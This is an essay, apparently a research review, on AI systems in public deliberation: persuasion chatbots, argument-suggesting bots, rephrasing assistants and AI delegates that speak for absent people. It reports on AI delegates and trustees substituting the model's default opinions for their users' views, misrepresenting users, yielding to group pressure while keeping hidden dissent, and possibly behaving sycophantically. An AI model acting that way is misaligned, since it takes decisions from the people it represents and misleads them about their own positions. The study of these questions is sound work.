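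The study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, emissions targets, ranked-choice voting and how chatbots should behave. 4,088 people in the United States rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models, and rated them again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel.

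About 44% of those who discussed the topic said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's ratings moved by 0.9 points on US politics and 1.3 points on chatbot policy. The chats tended to raise support for a proposal where the polls had raised it, and to lower support where the polls had lowered it. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions and didn't appear among the people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although users found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

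This is evidence against the fear that popular chatbots push opinion in some direction of their own, but it is weaker evidence that their influence is legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because accepting it only requires agreeing that a Deliberative Poll is a fair process. But the benchmark compares the results of the two processes, not how they work. A judge who always reached the same verdict as a jury would still not be giving anyone a jury trial. A poll gets its authority from a random sample, balanced materials, rival experts and opponents who answer back, and a private chat has none of these. A chatbot that misled people could also score well if it moved their opinions in the same direction as the poll.

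Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this. They say that chatbots may change beliefs by quite different routes, and they don't want developers to train models to score well. They also point out that experts choose a poll's briefing materials, that polls go out of date, and that a model might inform people better than the poll did and score lower as a result. The models may also have learned the polls' results from their training text, which would make the agreement less impressive.

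The benchmark's main comparison also uses average opinion, which doesn't show how far apart people are. Suppose half the residents rate the closure 8 and the other half rate it 2. After a weekend together, the supporters stay at 8 and the opponents rise to 4. After talking to chatbots instead, the supporters rise to 9.5 and the opponents to 2.5. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 6 to 4 after the weekend and grows from 6 to 7 after the chatbots.

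Something like this seems to have happened. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the original polls but didn't narrow in the chatbot study. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the chats, though not by significantly more than it did in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more sycophantic than political opponents, but they haven't confirmed this. People in the polls had also met their opponents, which they couldn't have done by chatting with a model.

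The benchmark measures only how people change. A model that never changed its position in response to a good objection could get a perfect score, so the benchmark can't detect one-way persuasion.

### Adding what nobody has said

An AI participant can contribute arguments without defending a position. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built one called ArgumentBot and tested it in discussions of whether to use AI in healthcare. They first surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society and turned the answers into a list of arguments. During a ten-minute online chat among four or five people, a language model compared the conversation with the list after two, five and eight minutes. Each time, the bot picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with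 a sentence of explanation.

In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 different arguments and groups with it raised 16.2. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labeled it. Calling it an AI made no significant difference, but its role mattered more. In the second experiment, the bot had a detectable effect when it appeared as a moderator or an "AI Moderator", but not when it appeared as an ordinary participant, with or without the AI label.

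The gain is modest. Responding to one of the bot's arguments counted as engaging with it, so a rise of one or two arguments after the bot had supplied three doesn't show that it prompted much new thinking. The bot also didn't equalize how much each person spoke. In the second experiment, people in most of the groups with a bot rated the discussion as less representative of different views, and people in all of those groups felt they had less opportunity to take part. The bot may have gotten in the way, or it may have made people notice how narrow their discussion had been by listing what they had missed. If the latter, the lower rating for representativeness was a sign of success.

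ArgumentBot can't be persuaded, but it avoids some of the trouble with one-way persuasion because it has no position of its own and chooses from its list at random. Its influence comes from the list, which people wrote, so a resident who thinks the list is slanted knows whom to ask.

Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared an AI that spoke up for missing viewpoints with one that summarized the discussion and suggested compromises. Four groups of four people used each AI in a separate session to discuss offshore wind power and compulsory improvements to the energy performance of homes. The first AI used profiles built from a Dutch climate consultation with more than 12,000 participants. Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when they used the compromise-seeking AI, while most groups became more moderate with the AI that represented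 missing viewpoints.

Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive because the study had only 16 participants, all students on one master's course, and no comparison group without AI. The pattern is still plausible, because in a group where three of four people oppose a policy, the common ground is likely to be close to the majority's position. The students also said that hearing missing viewpoints helped them understand other people's reasons, but it had no effect on their respect or empathy for those people.

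### A rephrasing assistant

The 2023 experiment on gun regulation that produced the four-question scale of democratic reciprocity was based on the idea that people who are arguing may need more help with their manners than with their arguments. Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them and let them chat online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant occasionally suggested three other versions of a message that person had written. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

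The assistant benefited its users' partners most. Compared with people in ordinary chats, partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher, on questions such as whether they had felt understood, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points, though fewer than half the participants were in chats that long. The people who used the assistant didn't enjoy the conversation more, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners'. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted everyone again nearly three months later.

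The assistant has no opinion on guns, so one-way persuasion is hardly an issue, but sincerity is a worry. If a model wrote the florist's message to the cyclist, "I can see how much the quiet matters to you", he may credit her with an understanding she doesn't have. She did read it and decide to send it, which counts for something. But restating someone's point is supposed to show that one has listened, and the assistant lets her send a restatement without having listened. The experiment measured whether partners felt understood, not whether the other person had understood them.

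### Changed views without more respect

In 2025 several of the same researchers tried the opposite approach and had AI argue. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their starting view in one of four ways:

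- a general persuasive message;
- a message tailored to the person's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from therapy, in which the model asked questions to bring out the person's own doubts and had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

People in the control groups read or chatted about board games.

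Every method moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except the interview on immigration, which had no clear effect. Tailored messages and conversations added little to the effect of the plain message. Democratic reciprocity rose significantly only in the two kinds of conversation about schools, with no clear rise on immigration. People had moved closer to their opponents' position without coming to see those opponents as more reasonable or more deserving of respect.

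Argyle and colleagues suggest that the schools conversations were different because the model often argued in them for tolerating a diversity of views. If so, people became a little more tolerant because of those arguments, not because conversation in general has that effect.

In the experiments with the rephrasing assistant, people became more willing to hear their opponents out but kept their own views. In those with the persuasive AI, people changed their views but mostly respected their opponents no more than before. The resident who opposes a Sunday market could be talked into accepting one and still think badly of the stallholders. An assembly that wanted its members to respect each other would therefore gain little by making them agree.

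### Questions before the discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial in which an AI talked to people before a group discussion but took no part in the discussion. The participants were Americans recruited to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral introduction. For the next seven minutes, some people chatted with an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The AI was instructed to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. Others answered much the same questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Participants then held text discussions in groups of three, grouped with people who had prepared in the same way.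 The trial was completed by 1,173 people in 391 groups.

The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Compared with written reflection, talking to the AI most clearly improved how well people justified their positions.

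This study is the best evidence so far that an AI can improve how people reason with one another, because it measured what they said to each other, not only what they reported feeling. However, the same language model that asked the questions, Google's Gemma 4, also did the scoring. If Gemma favors a style of reasoning that its questions encourage, the scores would be too high. The researchers checked its scoring against another Google model and human ratings of 108 messages and found good agreement, which reduces this concern.

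The effects on attitudes were smaller. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI felt they understood the other side's reasons slightly better than people in either of the other two groups did, and they reported slightly more empathy than those who had written alone (d = 0.15). After the discussion, the three groups had converged on most measures, though the AI group still reported slightly more empathy than the writing group. Talking with opponents seems to have given the other two groups much of the benefit that the AI group had gained beforehand.

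Although the AI questioner was neutral, 30% of its users shifted their position on the policy during the seven minutes, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the session, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same directions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI didn't systematically steer anyone. That is a fair reading for a group that meets after using the AI, but a town that skipped the meeting couldn't rely on it.

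### Arguing the other side

Teachers often ask students to defend a position they reject, to help them see its merits. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this works with an AI opponent. They asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a political issue, such as voting by mail. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

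Playing devil's advocate worked less well than expected. People who defended their own view while the AI argued against it moved further toward the other side than people who played devil's advocate (d = 0.20), and the gap between how warmly they felt about the two sides shrank more (d = 0.21). People who argued against their own view with the AI reported less understanding of their opponents' perspective than those who did so in an essay (d = 0.53). This is probably because the AI was defending what they believed, and doing it well. A cyclist who has to make the shopkeepers' case against an articulate defender of cycling may come away more convinced of his own view.

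When the AI looked for common ground instead of trying to win, people who argued against their own view ended up feeling warmer toward opponents and more empathetic. They also became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in general over the two weeks after the first session. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people come up with themselves may take time to affect them, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis, and a third of the participants had dropped out by the second session.

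The study has no group in which two people argued with each other, so it can't separate the effect of an AI partner from the effect of having any partner. People who argued for their own view with the AI expressed less support for democratic norms afterward than people who defended theirs in an essay, although many had started at the top of that scale and could not score any higher.

### Arguing compared with asking and rephrasing

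| Study | What the AI did | People's own views | Attitudes or conduct toward opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, 2023 | Rephrased messages between two people | No added change | More reciprocity, gone within three months |
| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | Argued in conversation | Changed on both topics | More reciprocity on one topic of two |
| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | Asked questions in order to persuade | Changed on one topic of two | More reciprocity on the same topic |
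| Li and colleagues | Asked neutral questions before a discussion | Changed earlier, but no more overall | Better discussion, slightly more empathy than after writing |
| Zhu and colleagues | Argued against the person's own view | Changed toward the AI's side | Warmer feelings, possibly more so than after an essay |

These results don't establish that AI should ask and rephrase but not argue. The studies used different topics, measures and models, from GPT-3 in 2022 to Gemma 4 in 2026. More importantly, people in the rephrasing and self-reflection experiments went on to talk to other people, so the AI had a chance to improve that conversation. The studies where AI argued included no such conversation. An AI that challenged people for seven minutes before they met might prepare them just as well as one that asked neutral questions, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. Their comparison with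 written reflection shows that asking questions interactively helps, not that neutral questions work better than challenges.

The 2025 experiments by Argyle and colleagues come closest to isolating the difference, because they randomly assigned people to a model that argued or a model that asked questions, on the same topic and for the same number of turns. The two models had about the same effect on reciprocity, increasing it when the topic was schools but not when it was immigration. This does not support the idea that questions build more respect than arguments do. But both models were designed to change people's minds, so the experiments did not compare persuasion with neutral help.

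It also shows why asking questions isn't always more respectful than arguing. An AI that argues for the closure gives a resident reasons she can dispute. An AI instructed to persuade her through questions leaves her with a conclusion that feels like her own and no argument to dispute. The open argument is therefore better by the standard of mutual justification. A neutral questioner avoids this problem only if it really is neutral, and the experiment on feminism suggests that a system meant to be non-directive can still steer people.

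A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same model, topic and amount of time, and vary only whether the AI argued, asked neutral questions or helped with wording. The participants would then discuss the topic with one another, and the researchers would measure their reciprocity that day and again months later. The researchers could also borrow a test from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which people chatted with a bot playing a typical political opponent and then had to choose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real opponent or reflecting on their own death.

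## AI delegates that deliberate for absent people

The nurse who works nights has told her delegate that she wants the street left open, because she drives along it to the hospital at half past five. While she is asleep, a father tells the assembly that a car knocked his daughter off her bicycle there in April. The nurse has treated children after accidents like that, and if she had been in the room she might have changed her mind.

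Both of the delegate's options look wrong. If it adopts the father's view, it attributes to the woman it represents a view she doesn't hold. If it repeats her position whatever he says, it isn't deliberating, and she could have sent a letter instead. An AI participant can change its position without committing anyone else, and a mediator doesn't need a position, so neither faces this dilemma.

### Instructions or judgment

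Members of parliament have long faced a similar choice between following their voters' opinions and using their own judgment. Edmund Burke argued for using judgment in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, just after the city had elected him to the House of Commons. He told the voters that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his work, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He also asked what sense there was in deciding before the discussion, or in leaving the decision to people three hundred miles from the arguments.

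According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* (2014), theorists call a representative who follows constituents' preferences a delegate, and one who follows their own judgment a trustee. An AI delegate could play either role, despite its name. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought theorists should preserve the paradox these two roles create. She wanted citizens to protect the autonomy of both the representative and the people represented.

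The dispute changes when the representative is software. Burke represented a whole city whose people disagreed with one another, so he couldn't have followed all their instructions. The nurse's delegate has only her instructions to follow and can reach her phone in a second, which greatly weakens Burke's point about distance. Half of Pitkin's advice also no longer applies if a program has no autonomy that citizens need to protect.

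The biggest difference between human and AI trustees is whose judgment they use. Bristol's voters chose Burke and could replace him at the next election. Members of parliament who think for themselves also differ in their judgments, but if five hundred residents send AI trustees that run on the same model, those trustees may all judge in nearly the same way.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, looked for this effect. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and asked four models to vote on policies for them. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well a yes or a no would serve the voter. In one version they combined two estimates for each option:

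*U* = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit.

The option with the higher total got the vote. Suppose a model scores the closure at 30 for the nurse in the short term and 70 in the long term, and an open street at 60 and 40. In this example, whoever sets α, the weight on the short-term score, decides her vote. With α at 0.8, the open street wins 56 to 38, but with α at 0.2, the closure wins 62 to 44.

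On issues where experts disagree, trustees that emphasized the long term moved toward the model's default, meaning the position it took when it had no voter to represent. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The pattern was strongest for Republican and lower-income voters, so a town that used trustees would probably override some residents more than others.

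Trustees also voted more often with expert opinion on questions such as cutting carbon emissions, which Fulay and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But every model's default already matched expert opinion on those questions, so the trustees may have reasoned well about voters' interests or just reverted to the default. The voters were invented and the models are now old, so these shifts may differ in size for current systems.

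### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where people send AI delegates into discussions. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a research fellowship in 2026. If the nurse used it, the process would go like this:

1. The delegate interviews her. Its instructions tell it to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful she says about her values.
2. It writes what it learns into a memory, a plain text document that it draws on in every later discussion.
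3. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges its memory sufficient for. In each, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences. She can also send it to a particular discussion, and then it interviews her on that topic first.
4. Any delegate may propose a group statement if it finds an important position missing. Every delegate ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method, the pairwise count that the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the current winner.
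5. She can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement her delegate wrote, and the site then recounts. A weekly email shows her the action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

Discussions have no rounds and no fixed end. When a delegate proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every earlier ranking until the other delegates next check in.

Habermolt's instructions for writing an opinion settle the dilemma in favor of loyalty. They give the delegate only its user's profile and tell it to state her position in the first sentence, without hedging or presenting both sides. If the profile gives no clear signal, the delegate should say it has no clear position. The father's story could influence the nurse's delegate through a statement that came up for ranking, but the delegate is instructed to rank statements by how well they fit the values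 the nurse already has. The site collects and counts positions, and the delegates don't argue with one another directly.

### What Habermolt's users did

By the time of the paper, the site had accumulated 140 discussions, 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions. To see whether the opinions reflected individual users, *Habermolt* measures how similar they were to others in the same discussion, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from delegates that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

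A likely explanation is that the model fills in whatever the user hasn't told it, in much the same way for everyone. The evidence is weak, though, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more distinctive views to begin with.

Users could have corrected their delegates, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, say that nobody bothers to check a delegate when the outcome won't change anything. They warn that a delegate whose user never comes back ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

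The few corrections users made show what goes wrong. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Another complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." A third objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The delegate conceded the point in its rewrite but kept its original conclusion about world government, and the user gave up.

When a user edits an opinion, the site doesn't record why. The nurse might be fixing her delegate's mistake, or she might have read the winning statement and changed her mind. If it was a mistake, the delegate may have misrepresented her in other discussions too, and somebody should correct those opinions. Editing the delegate's memory currently affects only future opinions, so she would have to find the old ones herself. If she changed her mind, the old opinions were accurate when the delegate wrote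 them, and her edit might be a sign that the deliberation persuaded her. *Habermolt* suggests asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind".

### Agreement among delegates

Low and Duys compare their ranking method to a popularity contest that bland statements tend to win. The method, like the Habermas Machine's count, produces a winner whether or not the users agree.

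In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared human and AI agreement using records of 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards one must turn over to check a rule. Shao gave each person an AI stand-in that started from that person's first answer, then had the stand-ins discuss the puzzle in the same groups.

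About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and human agreement across all the groups ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao scored final answers. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. The people reached full agreement in 51.1% of these groups. Their stand-ins, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed in 85.2% of the same groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

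The stand-ins often agreed on wrong answers. When Shao replaced the familiar cards with neutral words, 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed, including the 74% of groups that agreed on a wrong answer. Some groups also agreed without discussion. When Shao hid the stand-ins' messages from one another on the original puzzle, 91% of the groups in reasoning mode still ended with identical answers, compared with 31% in chat mode. Stand-ins built on one model can evidently reach the same answer separately, which a reader of the final answers could easily mistake for persuasion.

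The street question has no correct answer, so the results may not apply to it. Shao found that the stand-ins converged too little on a subjective task.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had groups of six simulated Korean citizens discuss policy questions, such as whether environmental policy should rely on stricter penalties or voluntary efforts. Each group began with three agents on each side. After three rounds of discussion, between 35 and 50% of the agents running on GPT-6 Sol had changed sides. But for five of the six models tested, the average final split was nearly the same even when each agent could see only its own remarks. Far fewer agents changed sides when the researchers restated each agent's starting position in a single line.

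Without a reminder of her position, the nurse's delegate may drift from it for reasons that have little to do with the father, but with a reminder it may hardly move even if he has a good case. Rating the quality of the conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as well for respect and for responding to others as rooms where people did.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the agents' responses to an argument depended on who it was attributed to. With each model, they built 498 agents from the survey records of a 2017 South Korean poll, in which a panel of citizens deliberated about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Each agent then read an argument against its position. Between 81 and 93% switched sides when a label attributed the argument to their own previous turn. In every model, fewer switched when the label attributed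 it to another participant than when there was no label. A delegate that behaved this way would discount an argument because it came from someone it was supposed to listen to.

During the real three-day session, the share of the panel in favor of finishing the reactors barely changed, from 59.3% to 59.2%, but all six groups of agents ended with majorities against. The agents had only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and a delegate that had interviewed its user properly might do better.

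How easily a delegate gives way also depends on the model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tested ten agents that were given firm, opposing positions. Agents running on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two separate camps, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 abandoned their positions under group pressure. The nurse is unlikely to know whether her delegate runs on a model that holds its position or one that gives way.

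Even an agent that gives way may not have changed much internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, some of these agents still internally represented the premise behind their original answer, although they no longer stated it. A transcript can therefore overstate how much the delegates agree, which is a separate question from whether the people they speak for agree.

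### How people feel about being represented

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had delegates for simulated people write AI policy in 1,000 discussions. These delegates also agreed easily, so much so that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers then had delegates divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that giving more to one meant giving less to another.

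In the budget task, 746 people in the United States each went through three processes, on topics such as privacy. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part, 6.9 for having a delegate and 6.1 for the single AI.

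Participants rated having a delegate about as fair as taking part themselves, and they generally agreed that it had represented their opinions accurately. But one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled", and another felt a loss of agency. Participants split evenly on how delegates would compare with a discussion among humans, which the study didn't include.

People's own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when a delegate spoke for them. This seems to suggest that people can change their minds through a proxy almost as well as in person. But the participants gave ratings and comments during each process, so they were awake and paying attention, unlike the nurse. The figure also counts movement in any direction, and some of it may only reflect slightly different answers the second time. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge the risk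 that the human isn't present to reconsider.

The study also raises a problem for equal standing. In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, delegates won budgets closer to their users' wishes if the users told them to write more, cooperate less or state exact figures. Delegates that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. The nurse and the shop owner would have one delegate each, but the owner could get more out of hers by telling it to write at length and concede little. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process in this way. Organizers could cap message length and give everyone the same model. It would be harder to even out how stubborn people tell their delegates to be, and some users have good reason to hold firm.

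### The outcome she would have reached

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a formal target for a delegate. It doesn't have to say what the nurse would have said. It has to lead to an outcome that is equivalent, on average, to the one the group would have reached with her there. In simplified form, the target is

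E[*g*(ω, θ) | she takes part] = E[*g*(ω, θ) | her delegate takes part],

where ω is the outcome, θ stands for people's preferences, *g* is how much each person values the outcome given those preferences, and E is the average over the ways the discussion might go. If the nurse would have had a 60% chance of an outcome she values at 8 and a 40% chance of one she values at 3, her average is 6, and her delegate should produce an average of 6 for her too. This leaves the delegate free to differ from her in style, or in anything else that doesn't affect the result.

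The researchers tested this on records of 2,290 people who had used the Habermas Machine. They trained models to write a person's critique of the draft statement from the opinion that person had already written, then replaced real critiques with the models' versions. A scoring model predicted that the final statement would suit the people whose critiques were replaced as well as before, or nearly so. This was a fairly easy test because the models replaced only one step, and unusual critiques tended not to affect the machine's output anyway. The machine's users also see only its drafts, so nothing else could have changed their minds. Jarrett and colleagues present their delegates as a way to simulate decisions and don't recommend them as substitutes for people.

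The target is harder to apply to someone whom the discussion would have persuaded. Suppose the nurse's vote is decisive and the father would have convinced her to support a partial closure. The table shows how much she would value each outcome.

| What happens | By the view she gave her delegate | By the view she would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| She attends, the father persuades her, and the street partly closes | 5 | 7 |
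| Her delegate follows her instructions, and the street stays open | 8 | 4 |

Jarrett and colleagues hold preferences fixed, so their comparison uses a single column. In the first column, the loyal delegate gets the absent person an 8, where she would have gotten herself a 5. The target is to match the result she would have gotten, not to get the best one, so the delegate misses it by 3 points. It misses by 3 points in the second column too. It can hit the target only by changing sides when she would have.

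Nobody could check whether the delegate had done so correctly, because the nurse wasn't there. The results from the Korean agents and the earlier comparison of five models with American voters in a Deliberative Poll suggest that models predict such changes badly. Under this target, good and bad reasons also count equally. If the nurse would have given in because she was exhausted after a shift and wanted to go home, her delegate would have to give in too. Matching the outcome is therefore a reasonable standard for a simulation, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberated well.

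Even if the delegate predicted the nurse's view correctly, she would have taken no part in the decision. She would wake up to find that the delegate had supported the closure on her behalf because of an accident she had never heard of. Low and Duys accept that knowing what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them, but an assembly might not notice the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a theory by the political scientist Andrew Rehfeld in which a representative is simply someone whom the relevant audience accepts as one. By that standard, the delegate could represent the nurse without her permission. According to the entry, the theory allows for undemocratic representation.

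An absent person could tell her delegate in advance to go along with the others if they make a good case. People often tell friends the same thing, but a friend has known her for years, and she can ask him afterward why he changed his mind. Given how models drift, giving a delegate this permission might mostly let it adopt the model's default opinion.

### Reporting back

A delegate could instead keep to the nurse's position and report the father's argument to her. It would answer questions from what she has told it, offer only concessions she has approved, and tell the father that it will pass his point on. When she gets up, she finds a short message saying that a car hit a child's bicycle on the street in April, that the father thinks a closure would prevent this, and that his opponents reply that it happened at eight in the morning, outside the proposed hours. She can keep her view, change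 it, or say that the delegate has misrepresented her. The delegate then gives the father her answer and her reason for it.

Under this rule, the nurse decides whether an argument persuades her. The delegate only has to recognize an argument that she hasn't answered yet. If it picks the wrong one, she wastes a minute reading, whereas a delegate that wrongly changes sides misuses her vote. Her three options also make the distinction that is missing from Habermolt's records.

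Jang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for using delegates this way. Over a discussion, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers therefore suggest using such discussions to find arguments rather than to predict opinions, though they couldn't test whether real people would raise the same arguments.

To the father, the delegate would resemble the shop owner's lawyer, whose role is acceptable partly because someone open to persuasion makes the decision. Here the nurse has the final say over her own position, so the arrangement works only if she reads the message. Habermolt's record on this is discouraging. Its weekly email resembles the rule, but it highlights the action most likely to misrepresent a user rather than the argument most likely to change her mind. People may respond better when the discussion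 will decide whether they can drive down their street.

Some people won't respond. If the nurse doesn't, the assembly could record that she hasn't confirmed her position since the father spoke, and count such positions separately. It shouldn't treat her silence as a rejection of his argument, because she may not have seen it.

A long session would produce far more arguments than the nurse could read, so the delegate would have to choose which to send, and its choices could steer her. If it sent only the best arguments against her view, day after day, it would be campaigning to change her mind. Each report should also include the strongest reply to those arguments and a link to everything else. Enríquez and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for AI in deliberation generally, including offering several options instead of a single recommendation and having humans approve what the AI produces.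 Like DemocracyNext, they also worry that people will get worse at reasoning if a model does it for them. Reporting back leaves some of the reasoning to the nurse, but it also takes more of her time, and she sent a delegate because she was short of it.

Timing is also a problem. If the assembly finds a compromise at three in the afternoon and votes at four, she will be asleep for both. She could approve a range beforehand, such as any closure that ends by five, and let the delegate bargain within it. That works for offers she can foresee, but if someone makes an argument she couldn't have foreseen, the organizers would have to keep the vote open until she has had a chance to read it.

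## Rules proposed in place of full reciprocity

Most proposed rules for AI in deliberation give people duties that make up for the system's inability to fully reciprocate. These duties include telling residents when a speaker is an AI, naming someone who is responsible for what it says, letting residents contest what it produces, publishing its instructions, and limiting its role. Similarly, an assembly's organizers would be responsible for keeping a vote open until a participant has replied.

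Hardly any of these rules are compulsory. Disclosure is the main exception, at least in the European Union. Weinberg finds a "near-total standards vacuum" for AI in deliberation, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms.

### Telling residents that a speaker is an AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious (current text in the European Commission's *Article 50*). The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European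 Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest how the duty would work at an assembly. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but calling the system an "assistant" or including a sentence in the terms and conditions is not. If a resident asks the system what it is, it has to tell her. In some groups, ArgumentBot appeared as an ordinary participant with no AI label. An organizer who did that in the EU today would probably break the law.

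Disclosure replaces only a small part of equal standing, by respecting residents' claim to know whether the speaker is someone who will live with the closure. The guidelines give it a more practical purpose, to help people judge how far to trust what they hear. Disclosure offers little protection against persuasion, though, since people who recognized that a chatbot was trying to persuade them still changed their views.

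The rule also covers only direct contact. If the florist sends the cyclist a message that a rephrasing assistant wrote, nobody has to tell him, because the guidelines exclude output that a person reviews and sends. Since the cyclist is the person who might be misled, an assembly could add a ground rule that members mention such help.

### Someone who answers for its words

Article 50 has a separate rule for published text. An organization that uses AI to write text informing the public about a matter of public interest must label it. The organization may omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to examine the substance and check the facts, not just the spelling. It also says the public should be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

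The law therefore lets an organization choose between a label and an editor, which is a poor choice to offer in public deliberation, where an assembly should want both. Without a label, residents may not realize that a machine wrote the words and that they should ask how it chose them, and they need an editor to answer their questions.

A named editor can be held accountable in a way that a system with no reputation to lose can't. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, an updated version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that this matters more for machines because a single model can repeat the same bias in every town that uses it. People who summarize public comments are biased too, but they can be made to answer for their biases, and the biases of many different people tend to cancel out.

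When a council hires a contractor to run the assembly, it isn't always clear who is responsible. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI does not count as the AI's user. By analogy, the contractor, not the council, would probably have to provide the label. But the contractor's work ends soon after the assembly, so residents would be better off if the contract also named a council official who will still be there when the closure is reviewed.

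### Contesting the output and reading the instructions

A right to contest the system's output is the closest substitute for openness to persuasion, because a good objection can then change that output even if it doesn't change the model. The right to correct a summary is one example, and people need a similar way to correct an AI participant. If the traffic engineer shows at one table that the system's accident figures are wrong, she could report this to the organizers, who would check it, add the correction to the system's instructions at the other four tables, and tell everyone who heard the false figures.

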